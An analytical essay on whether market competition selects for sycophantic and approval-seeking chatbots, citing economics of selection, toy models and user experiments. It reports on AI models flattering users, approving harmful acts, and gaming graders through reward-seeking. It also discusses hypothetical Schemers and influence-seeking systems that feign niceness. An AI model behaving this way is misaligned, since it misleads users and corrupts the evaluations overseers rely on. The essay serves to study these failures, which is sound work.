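# Does competition for users select for approval-seeking AI models?

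## The claim, and the view it answers

AI chatbots tend to agree with users, praise their work and reassure them, sometimes well beyond what the facts support. Researchers call this sycophancy. Some observers conclude that flattery is a business choice, since firms compete for users and can make a chatbot more or less agreeable. They see it as little evidence about whether AI systems will pursue the goals people intend for them. Others reply that competition for satisfied users favors models that please whoever is judging them, even when nobody at any firm wants such a model.

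Suppose a firm wants its chatbot to give better answers on science and coding. Its engineers build many versions, each with a slightly different training recipe, and drop those that do badly on tests of ability and safety. They then run an A/B test, giving the remaining handful to different groups of users and comparing how the groups respond. Users of one version click thumbs-up more often, and more of them come back the next day. That version also calls weak business plans brilliant, which nobody asked for, but the firm releases it because it did well in the test. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, went roughly this way, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The company withdrew the update within days.

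### What the words mean

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. Because this definition concerns outputs, researchers can test for sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) asked five chatbots to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. Comments on the same text were warmer when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and harsher when the user claimed to dislike it. Agreeableness, a broader notion, is the adjustable degree to which a model's answers affirm the user. A fair amount of it is harmless or even kind. At high levels it becomes sycophancy, though nobody has set the threshold.

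Researchers use the word "sycophancy" loosely. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found it applied to anything from giving in on a factual question to keeping up a reassuring tone. The study also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors from highly non-sycophantic to highly sycophantic. Almost all of the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they differed a good deal on what it is. The group's average ratings were stable, but the reliability of a single expert's rating was only 0.184. Roughly, this means that less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings came from the behaviors themselves, and the rest came from differences among the experts and from noise. On average, the experts rated dropping a correct answer when the user pushes back as the most sycophantic behavior, and a merely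 deferential tone as close to neutral.

How sycophantic a model appears depends on which behavior is tested. SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it covers, while ELEPHANT, which tests for social validation in advice, ranks Gemini as the least. Anyone who claims that sycophancy is rising, or that users like it, therefore has to specify which behavior they mean.

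A model is approval-seeking if it chooses outputs because they will earn a high rating, whether or not they are true or useful. The evaluator who gives that rating can be a user, a paid rater, a visitor to a public leaderboard who votes between two answers, or an automatic grader. Two chatbots can flatter equally often for different reasons. One has picked up a habit of using warm phrases with everybody. The other produces whatever the current evaluator will score well, so it flatters a user who likes flattery, writes a stern critique for a rater who admires sternness, and games an automatic test if that raises its score. Ordinary conversation may never reveal which is which. Sharma and colleagues use "sycophancy" for both the behavior and the motive, describing it as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Ye and colleagues use the word only for the pattern in the outputs, because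 most studies cannot observe intent. Their usage is safer because it leaves the question of motive open.

That question belongs to the study of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Ajeya Cotra called one kind of model a "Sycophant" in the 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, using an analogy about hiring. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, based only on interviews and work trials. Some applicants want to look after the child. Others, the Sycophants, will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and the Schemers have their own plans and will behave until they have the job. All of them can pass the trial. Cotra argues that training also selects on outward performance, so a developer can end up with a model that pursues approval itself. A financial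 adviser model of that sort might put its customers into Ponzi schemes, because the apparent returns would please them for a while. This is very different from praising a bad poem, and whether the two are related is a large part of the dispute.

### How firms train chatbots, and Goodhart's law

Training has three main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of answering questions. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers, written by people or earlier models, so that it responds in the style of an assistant. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, they score the model's responses to prompts and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less so. The scores combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists whether answers are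 correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's own rules of conduct and liked by users, and points out that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. One common signal comes from a preference model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it can predict which answer a person would prefer. Firms can also use user signals, meaning data on how actual users react, such as thumbs up or down, votes between two answers, and return rates. They can use these signals both as a reward during training and to decide which finished version to release.

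In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." For chatbots, the measure is the satisfaction score, meaning any measured sign that users like a model. It stands in for user benefit, which is what users would endorse on reflection and over time. The two usually go together, because people like correct and useful answers. But if praise also raises the score a little, then of two about equally useful versions of a chatbot, the one that praises users more will score higher. Sharma and colleagues measured something close to this. They generated many answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest on a preference model from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude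 chatbots. These answers were less truthful than those they got by the same method after instructing the preference model to favor truth. However, as they selected harder on the ordinary preference model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. In a firm-level Goodhart effect, the satisfaction score also diverges from user benefit, but the cause is that firms compete on the score.

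### The commercial-choice view and the reply

According to the commercial-choice view, sycophancy is a product setting. In *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke compares it to subscriptions that are easy to start and hard to cancel, and judges it "largely deliberate", a way to do well on leaderboards and keep users. There is good evidence that firms control the setting. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update and released a less validating model that August. By the autumn, after complaints that the new model felt cold, it was letting customers pick a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy. They interpret this to mean that firms could build more sycophantic models but currently choose not to. Someone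 who holds the commercial-choice view then argues, as Goedecke does not, that sycophancy falls outside the concerns of alignment researchers, who worry about goals that arise in capable systems against their developers' wishes and that developers cannot simply switch off. A trait that a company can reduce in one release and offer as an option in the next doesn't look like such a goal, so the proper response to flattery would be consumer protection and better product management.

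On the market-selection view, firms can adjust the setting, but competition for users guides how they do it. Market selection is the process by which models and firms that score well with users are kept, copied and grown while others are dropped. If users score agreeable models higher, each firm has a reason to make its models more agreeable, and a firm that refuses may lose users to one that doesn't. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, write of "perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist", since in their experiments the feature that caused harm also drove engagement. Goedecke, despite stressing that firms act deliberately, makes the similar point that the incentives remain even if OpenAI backs off. The market-selection view goes further than either. On this view, repeated selection for high ratings yields models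 that are good at getting high ratings from any evaluator, which is the sort of model alignment researchers worry about. The business explanation would then describe how a misaligned model might arise, so it gives no reason to worry less.

Users disagree in much the same way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments in which some people argue that OpenAI engineered the agreeable behavior to keep subscribers, while others think that users collectively shaped it. These are opinions about a process the commenters could not see, but both could be true of the same product.

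### Three senses of "intent"

Both could be true because "intent" can refer to what a designer wants, what a firm decides, or what a market produces. In the hypothetical firm, the designers wanted better answers on science and coding. They may have disapproved of flattery outright, as OpenAI did in its published rules for its models at the time of the GPT-4o update. Intent in this first sense is a fact about the minds of particular people, so their sincere denial settles whether they had it.

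The firm's decision, by contrast, was deliberate. A manager looked at the test results and released the version with the best numbers. If colleagues had warned the manager about the flattery, the decision was also informed. But the manager chose the version for its high score, and the flattery came with it. Whether the manager also chose the flattery depends partly on what we mean by "chose", just as it does when a factory owner picks the cheapest process and it produces smoke.

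A market can produce flattering chatbots without anyone deciding to make them. If ten firms release chatbots that happen to differ in agreeableness, and users drift toward the more agreeable ones, then after a few years most people will be talking to an agreeable chatbot, even though no firm ever adjusted its own. Goedecke says that a dark pattern can be accidental, because a user who can't cancel a subscription doesn't care whether the button is broken on purpose. That is right about the harm to the user, but it doesn't help much in predicting what firms will do next, since a firm that can fix an accident at once may be slow to fix something that brings in customers.

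Defenders of the commercial-choice view who say that firms choose flattery are mostly talking about the firm's decision, and there they have a strong case. But their conclusion also requires that the firm could choose otherwise at a bearable cost, which depends on the market. None of the three senses refers to the model. Whether a model itself aims at approval is a separate question, because training could produce such a model even if no designer or manager wanted one and the market did not favor one.

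### The four links

The market-selection reply is a chain of four claims:

1. Users reward agreeableness. Between answers of similar usefulness, they rate the more affirming one higher, or come back to it more.
2. Users' reactions decide which models firms train and ship.
3. A firm that holds back loses ground to its rivals.
4. What results is approval-seeking, and not only a polite style.

A chain like this is weaker than it seems on a quick read. Someone who gave each link an 80% chance of holding, granted the ones before it, should give the whole chain about 41%. The links also rest on different kinds of evidence. The first two have plenty of support from expert opinion. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 74.5% agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses, and 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. But most of these experts are academics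 who study the subject, and their agreement can't replace observing what users do. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a more sycophantic version of a chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. If that result holds generally, selection by users could push against extreme flattery.

Only the third link involves competition. A firm with no rivals could still run A/B tests, release the version users liked best, and end up with a flattering chatbot, because it wants people to use its product more. Competition adds a penalty for firms that hold back. So evidence that OpenAI shipped a sycophantic model because its testers liked it supports the second link but not the third. To test the third, one would want to know what happened to a firm that made its model less agreeable while its competitors did not.

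The alignment conclusion depends on the fourth link, because the other three could all hold and produce nothing worse than effusive chatbots. The fourth link is also the hardest to test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, study a close relative of approval-seeking called reward-seeking, a trained tendency to pursue whatever the training process scores highly. They point out that a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions, for instance by leading the model to believe that the grader rewards something its developers would reject. Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of an OpenAI model from a training run focused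 on capabilities, and found that later versions more often did what they believed the grader rewarded. That run had nothing to do with attracting users. Approval-seeking could therefore be common for reasons that have little to do with competition for users, in which case the reply's conclusion would be true but its explanation wrong.

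## How selection can favor a trait that nobody chose

Selection can spread flattery through an industry without anyone aiming at it. It requires variation, meaning that some members of a group have more of a trait than others; sorting, meaning that members with the trait last longer or multiply faster; and inheritance, meaning that the next generation resembles the members that did well. Biologists divide up these conditions in slightly different ways. For example, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes a textbook version by Mark Ridley that counts reproduction as a separate condition. None of these versions requires anyone to want the result.

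Chatbots can meet all the conditions for selection. Engineers try different training recipes, so versions vary in agreeableness. Firms use A/B tests to choose among their own versions, and users choose among firms by switching. New models inherit traits when engineers build them from the last successful model, or when a rival copies what seems to work.

### Firms that survive without planning to

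Economists have long argued over whether selection acts on firms in a similar way. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that under uncertainty firms can't use profit maximization as a guide, as textbook theory assumed. Each possible action has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can know beforehand which action will earn the most. But firms that make losses still disappear and leave the profitable ones, whatever reasoning led to their decisions. Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. An observer who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic later, even though none of the travelers knew which road to take. The survivors look as if they had adapted to the environment, but they were selected by it, or "adopted" in Alchian's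 term.

In Alchian's scheme, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Firms copy what successful firms have in common because they can't tell which part of it mattered. They also copy imperfectly, and some of their mistakes are improvements. A firm can stay successful for a long time through luck alone. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to match coins, and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. A firm that copies a popular chatbot may therefore copy its flattery, even if the flattery had nothing to do with its popularity.

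To survive competition, a product only has to be better than its existing rivals, even if they are all poor. Users also can't choose a product that nobody has built. How common a behavior becomes therefore depends on how often firms try it as well as how much it helps them compete. If every firm tunes its models on similar ratings, users may never encounter a highly capable chatbot that doesn't flatter, and we can then learn little from their choices about whether they would have preferred one.

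Alchian also explains why managers' accounts of their motives are limited evidence of how an industry will change. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman surveyed says he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used less labor for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry's average ratio of labor to capital falls as though managers had responded to the higher wages. Friedman (1953) compared such surveys to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. Likewise, an AI firm's sincere statement that it dislikes flattery is weak evidence about which chatbots most people will be using in five years.

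Friedman argued that even if firms act from habit or at random, those whose behavior happens to match profit maximization will prosper, and the rest will shrink unless somebody outside keeps paying for them. Economists may therefore treat firms "as if" they maximized profit. Alchian claimed only that relatively better firms survive, and both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximization now claim his 1950 article for their side, according to *One analogy can hide another* (2009). Anyone who says that competition is bound to produce the most flattering chatbot that users will accept is reasoning like Friedman. Alchian's version supports only the weaker claim that the surviving chatbots will tend to score better with users than the ones they displaced.

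Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, tested Friedman's claim with simple models of competing firms. In a later essay, *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter recalls that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned, including heredity. If firms acted at random each year, this year's winner would be a different sort of firm next year, so the effects of selection could not accumulate. Winter therefore distinguished a firm's actions from its rules of action, the lasting habits by which it sets prices or decides on investment. Tokumaru explains in *Innovation and Organization* that this distinction also means firms with different rules can survive side by side. If a clumsy rule and a profit-maximizing rule recommend the same output at today's price, both firms break even and neither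 disappears. Their results would differ only if the price changed. User ratings likewise can't distinguish a habitual flatterer from an approval-seeking model while both give the same answers.

Selection also requires steady conditions, because it takes time and can't push consistently in one direction if the ranking of the competitors keeps changing. Richard Nelson and Winter observed in a 1982 book that which decision rule earns the most may depend on market conditions. Alchian had conceded something similar, since a firm in a changing environment can't compare the results of different actions. Edith Penrose argued in 1952 that firms act on their environment as well as react to it, which makes the survivors very hard to predict. Chatbot firms also affect their environment, since people who have spent two years with an effusive assistant may come to expect one, or grow sick of it.

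*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) examines Friedman's argument mathematically. In its main model, firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Under fairly mild conditions, profit maximizers do drive out the others, which supports half of Friedman's argument. But prices move as firms grow and shrink, and the economy can cycle forever without reaching an efficient outcome. When Blume and Easley added investors with differing beliefs, profit maximizers did not always drive out the others, because mistaken investors sometimes kept unprofitable firms alive. An AI firm with patient backers might likewise lose users for years without disappearing, whether it lost them by flattering too much or too little.

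### Two statements of the idea in AI safety

Alignment researchers have used the same reasoning to describe how AI development could go badly without anyone intending it. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. If you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error won't work if you want to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because you can't quickly measure whether you have succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of goals, since it searches through enormous numbers of strategies for whichever one scores best. People would improve their measures and ban the worst abuses, which would work for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated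 for them to keep up. One of Christiano's examples is the difference between improving a person's reported life satisfaction and helping that person live well, which is close to the difference between a satisfaction score and user benefit.

The second half of the essay is about patterns that seek to expand their own influence, such as an organism, a corrupt bureaucracy or a company obsessed with growth. Christiano argues that training, like a competitive economy or an ecosystem, can favor them. A system that wants influence and understands its situation will score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to get influence. If developers then give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes its best strategy. The argument requires a system with its own aims and a detailed understanding of the world, and Christiano does not know how often training would produce one.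 Flattery chosen by A/B test fits the first half of the essay much better than the second.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, focuses on the process that connects individual systems rather than on the systems themselves. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to play out whichever participants carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Someone who wanders off will hurry to catch up, and people at the front may change places with those at the back, but the group still arrives. In the essay's main scenario, companies adopt AI software that does the work of managers. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so automation spreads until nobody can steer the resulting web of companies, which eventually uses up resources that people need to live. In a second version, software replaces engineers before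 managers, and the ending is the same. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat does.

Such an outcome can be described as the sum of many firms' decisions or as the result of competitive pressure, and Critch treats these descriptions as complementary. The first suggests improving how firms behave, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, writes in an online comment that the concept suits cases where market structure, such as monopoly or regulation, explains more than the conduct of particular firms.

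These scenarios show that such a process is conceivable, but they are not evidence that one is under way. One could test whether the chatbot market is robust in Critch's sense by seeing whether a firm that makes its model plainer reverses the change because of lost users and worried managers. Critch also notes that competitive dynamics differ between industries, and that firms in some industries have competed to raise standards. The process also continues only while firms fail to make a deal, and rivals who all dislike where they are heading have a reason to negotiate one.

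### One firm picks the best of ten

A small numerical example makes the mechanism easier to inspect. A firm builds ten versions of its chatbot, which differ in quality, *q*, and agreeableness, *a*. Quality covers how correct and useful the answers are. Agreeableness is measured from the level that serves users best, so *a* = 0 means a suitably kind chatbot and not a cold one. Each version's *q* and *a* are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The firm can't observe either. It sees only the satisfaction score:

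S = q + 0.5a

Users thus care about quality twice as much as about flattery. The firm ships the version with the highest *S*.

On average, the winner exceeds the average version by 1.38 in quality and 0.69 in agreeableness. The variance of *S* is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.12. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's score at about 1.72. The average gain in *q* is 1/1.25, or 80%, of that score, and the average gain in *a* is 0.5/1.25, or 40%.

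Most of what the firm got is a better product, and after one round it would be odd to complain. But suppose that the engineers build the next ten versions around the winner, and keep doing this. Suppose also that user benefit is

V = q − 0.5a²

Because *a* is squared, a little excess agreeableness does users almost no harm, while a lot does them great harm. The average winner then changes as follows.

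| Round | Quality *q* | Agreeableness *a* | Satisfaction score *S* | User benefit *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.38 | 3.44 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 4.13 | 2.06 | 5.16 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 5.51 | 2.75 | 6.88 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 8.60 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 8.26 | 4.13 | 10.32 | −0.27 |

The satisfaction score rises by 1.72 every round, so the firm's dashboard shows steady progress. User benefit peaks at round three and is below its starting point by round six, even though the chatbot is far more capable by then. Quality improves by the same amount each round, but the added agreeableness reduces user benefit by 0.24 in the first round and 2.60 in the sixth. If the firm had been able to see *q* and select on it alone, it would have gained 1.54 in quality per round and, on average, no agreeableness.

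If anything, the table slightly overstates the benefit to users, because it follows an average winner and real firms would have good and bad luck. The penalty is quadratic, so drifting further than average lowers user benefit by more than drifting less than average raises it. Averaged over many firms, user benefit peaks at about 0.94 in round two and is back to roughly zero by round four.

Flattery can spread even if users have no preference for it. Suppose *S* depends on quality alone, but the recipes that raise *q* also tend to raise *a*, with a correlation of 0.3. The average winner would then gain 1.54 in quality and 0.46 in agreeableness. Biologists say a trait like this "hitchhikes" on a favored one. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal issue on how firms evolve, gives this as one reason strong selection can spread harmful traits.

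It is more realistic to assume that users get tired of praise, and there is some evidence that they have a preferred level of it. The score might then be

S = q + 0.5a − 0.1a²

Raising agreeableness now changes the score by 0.5 − 0.2*a* per unit, which is positive below *a* = 2.5 and negative above it. If two versions are equally capable, the one closer to 2.5 wins, so agreeableness climbs toward 2.5 in shrinking steps and then hovers there. But users are best off at *a* = 0. At 2.5 they get about 3.1 points less benefit than they would from an equally capable chatbot at 0.

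Users' fatigue prevents the collapse shown in the table but leaves a permanent shortfall in user benefit. Quality keeps improving while the penalty stays fixed, so user benefit eventually passes its old peak. A chatbot in this version of the example can get better every year and still be worse than it should be, which would make the fault hard to see. Fatigue would remove the fault completely only if users marked a version down as soon as the trait exceeded the level that is good for them.

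Several assumptions drive these results:

- **Inheritance.** Each round starts from the winner's full *q* and *a*. If engineers corrected the tone before building the next versions, agreeableness would never accumulate.
- **A single score.** The firm ships whatever has the highest *S*. A separate test for flattery that could block a release would break the chain, provided that the test measured the right thing.
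- **Constant variation.** Every round offers as wide a range of quality and agreeableness as the last. If quality became harder to improve while tone stayed easy to change, user benefit would peak earlier.
- **Stable tastes.** The weights in *S* stay fixed for as long as the process runs, which is Winter's requirement of steady conditions.
- **One best level.** All users share the same ideal amount of agreeableness, and harm grows with the square of the excess. A different curve would move the peak, though any harm that eventually outgrows the gains in quality produces one.

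The first two matter most, and both concern what firms do internally. Someone who thinks firms can easily fix sycophancy is in effect denying one of them.

### Kinds of Goodhart effect

The gap between *S* and *V* has more than one cause. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), distinguish four ways a measure and a goal diverge.

The regressional kind appears when the measure is the goal plus something else, so selecting for high scores also selects for that other thing. In the first round of the example, 0.34 of the winner's 1.72 points comes from agreeableness. The extremal kind appears when a relationship that held in the ordinary range fails outside it. Near *a* = 0, a higher satisfaction score reliably means a better chatbot, but by round four it no longer does, so a firm that checked the relationship only once, early on, would have missed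 the problem.

In the causal kind of Goodhart effect, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. People who get good answers come back more often, but a firm that raises return visits by sending reminders hasn't improved any answers. In the adversarial kind, someone with their own aims learns what the measure is and games it. A firm might submit a version of its model built to charm the voters on a public leaderboard. A model could also game the measure if it could work out what its evaluator likes, and then the Goodhart effect would involve approval-seeking, not just a drift in tone.

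None of the four requires more than one firm. The firm-level version adds rivals, which matter most when somebody at the firm notices the problem, say at round three, and proposes to stop.

### Two firms and a smaller prize

Suppose that two firms share a market worth 100 points, and each can offer a plain chatbot or an agreeable one. If both are plain, they get 50 points each. If only one is agreeable, it attracts 60 points' worth of users but loses 5 points because flattery erodes trust, for instance when customers discover that the praise was empty. It therefore gets 55, and its rival gets 40. If both are agreeable, they split the market evenly and each loses 5 points, so they get 45 each. In each cell below, firm A's payoff comes first.

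| | Firm B plain | Firm B agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A plain** | 50 / 50 | 40 / 55 |
| **Firm A agreeable** | 55 / 40 | 45 / 45 |

If firm B is plain, firm A gets 55 by being agreeable instead of 50. If B is agreeable, A gets 45 by being agreeable instead of 40. Agreeableness is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. The same holds for B, so both end up with 45 when both could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives a precise meaning to the complaint that a firm "can't afford" to hold back. Each firm controls its own setting and would prefer that neither flattered, but neither can bring that about alone.

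If lost trust instead takes away 12 points, a lone agreeable firm gets 48, less than the 50 it would get by staying plain. If both firms are agreeable, they get 38 each, and either could get 40 by switching to plain. Each firm now does better by staying plain whatever its rival does, so competition discourages flattery. The better choice changes when the loss reaches 10 points, the number that flattery wins from a plain rival, even though users like flattery just as much in both cases. The commercial incentive to flatter depends on how the gain from flattery compares with the later loss, and people who disagree about whether competition breeds sycophancy are often disagreeing, without saying so, about which is larger.

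The outcome also depends on who bears the cost. Suppose flattery costs 12, but half of that falls on the rival, because a scandal over one chatbot makes people wary of all of them. If only one firm flatters, it gets 60 − 6 = 54 and its rival gets 40 − 6 = 34. If both flatter, they get 38 each. Flattery is again the better choice whatever the rival does, and the firms end up even further below 50 than in the original version.

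With more rivals, a firm would gain proportionally more users by making its chatbot agreeable. A 60–40 split implies that an agreeable chatbot is 1.5 times as attractive as a plain one. If users choose among ten firms in that proportion, a single agreeable firm's share would rise from 10% to about 14%, an increase of over 40%, compared with 20% when there are two firms. A lone firm in a market of fixed size would gain no users from an agreeable chatbot, so it would keep its chatbot plain.

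That fixed size is one of the assumptions behind the table. If flattery led people to use chatbots more, even a monopolist would have a reason to flatter, and two flattering firms might both gain. The table also depends on users noticing the difference and being able to switch, on lost trust showing up soon enough for managers to count it, and on the firms choosing once without making a deal. Firms that compete repeatedly can sometimes both hold back from flattery, because each knows that the other will retaliate. Finally, the table treats the firms as identical, but a firm that sells mostly to businesses that check its work would have different payoffs from one that sells companionship.

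### Choosing flattery and being sorted into it

The payoff table fits two different histories. In one, managers at both firms understand the numbers and reluctantly choose agreeableness. In the other, nobody has seen the table. Each firm keeps its existing house style, like the ten firms imagined earlier, and the payoffs determine how fast the agreeable and plain kinds grow. Lagueux (1998), in *Rationalité et sélection naturelle en économie*, warns that economists often blur this distinction by invoking natural selection in arguments that depend on firms adapting deliberately.

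With the same payoffs, flattery can spread even if no firm ever makes a decision about it. Suppose many firms meet in random pairs, and each kind grows in proportion to its average payoff. If a fraction *p* of them are agreeable, a plain firm earns 50 − 10p on average and an agreeable one earns 55 − 10p. Agreeable firms always earn 5 points more, so their share keeps rising. As they spread, the industry's average payoff falls, since it equals 50 − 5p.

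Managers who understand the table can switch in a single round, but sorting that starts with 10% agreeable firms needs roughly forty rounds to reach 90%. If a round is a quarter of a year, that takes a decade, and tastes and technology are unlikely to stay the same that long. Evidence from real industries in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* also suggests that sorting is slow, since firms are slow to appear and fail, and a weaker strategy with an early foothold may never be displaced. Large organizations can also survive while competing badly, because their size protects them.

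The histories would also respond differently to a change in the cost of flattery. If it rose from 5 to 12, firms that had chosen agreeableness would drop it at the next release, while firms that had merely happened to have an agreeable house style would keep it and slowly lose users. One could tell which history is happening by checking whether individual firms' models change in tone or stay the same while users move between them.

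With only a handful of large chatbot firms, users have little variety to sort, and few of the firms fail. Inside each firm, however, engineers may test dozens of versions in a year and build on the winners. Most sorting is therefore likely to happen among versions within firms, and the results spread as firms imitate each other. This makes sorting hard to distinguish from deliberate choice, because managers sort the versions by choosing among them.

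## What users reward, and whether supply has followed

The first step in the argument is that users reward agreeableness. The evidence supports this when the alternative is a chatbot that criticizes them. People rate the chatbot that takes their side as better and more trustworthy, and say they would come back to it. But they slightly prefer an ordinary chatbot, of the kind firms already sell, to a more flattering version.

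### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al.) first measures how often chatbots approve of what users have done or plan to do. The researchers gave about 11,600 prompts to 11 models, four of them commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven with downloadable weights. Another language model judged whether each reply explicitly approved or disapproved. On ordinary requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models approved about 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where voters had condemned the poster. The models approved in 51% of these cases. They also approved in 47% of cases involving statements about harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The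 paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, it is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio.

In *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the comparison with humans, arguing that highly rated online comments may not reflect real social life, where people flatter each other too (recounted in Simanaitis 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that no single human baseline is right, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and neutral outsiders. They had chosen judges with no stake in the dispute, and judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. Whether a user's friends would be more or less indulgent remains open. The first link doesn't depend on the answer, because users could reward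 agreeableness even if chatbots flattered no more than friends do.

Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to approval in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit voters had judged to be at fault in a dispute, then read a reply that either approved of the behavior or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an approving or a disapproving chatbot. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do.

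Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the approving chatbot 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. In the live conversations, approval raised quality ratings by 0.46 points and intention to return by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. After those conversations, people who had talked to the approving chatbot felt 25% more in the right about their quarrel and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The shifts were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in those disputes, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. If making up with people is part of what users would want on reflection, a single approving conversation was enough to raise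 the satisfaction score and lower user benefit.

Friendliness explains little of this. In one experiment, the researchers wrote half of the replies in a warm, human style and half in a neutral, machine-like one, and the style made no reliable difference to rated quality or willingness to return. In another, they told some participants that a person had written the reply. That belief raised rated quality by 0.64 points, while approval raised it by 0.90. A firm that cut the compliments and kept the approval would probably lose few users, but it wouldn't do much to reduce approval-seeking.

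Users also have trouble recognizing approval as flattery. Participants often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford (2026), reporting on the research, describes a user who asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The reply reads like analysis and never says outright that the lie was right. Someone who mistakes flattery for analysis will reward it as good analysis, so a survey asking whether people like flattery could easily miss the effect.

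These experiments are limited as evidence about the market. They measured people's stated intentions after one sitting, and they compared approval only with disapproval. The researchers left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. The live chats had no verdict on who was at fault, and according to the 2025 draft of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. Some participants may therefore have rated the disapproving chatbot lower because its criticism was unfair. The experiments show that people prefer being told they are right to being told they are wrong, but they don't show that people want as much agreement as possible.

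### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, included the missing middle case, a popular model with its default behavior. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), reports that 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, another challenged it, and the third was the default model.

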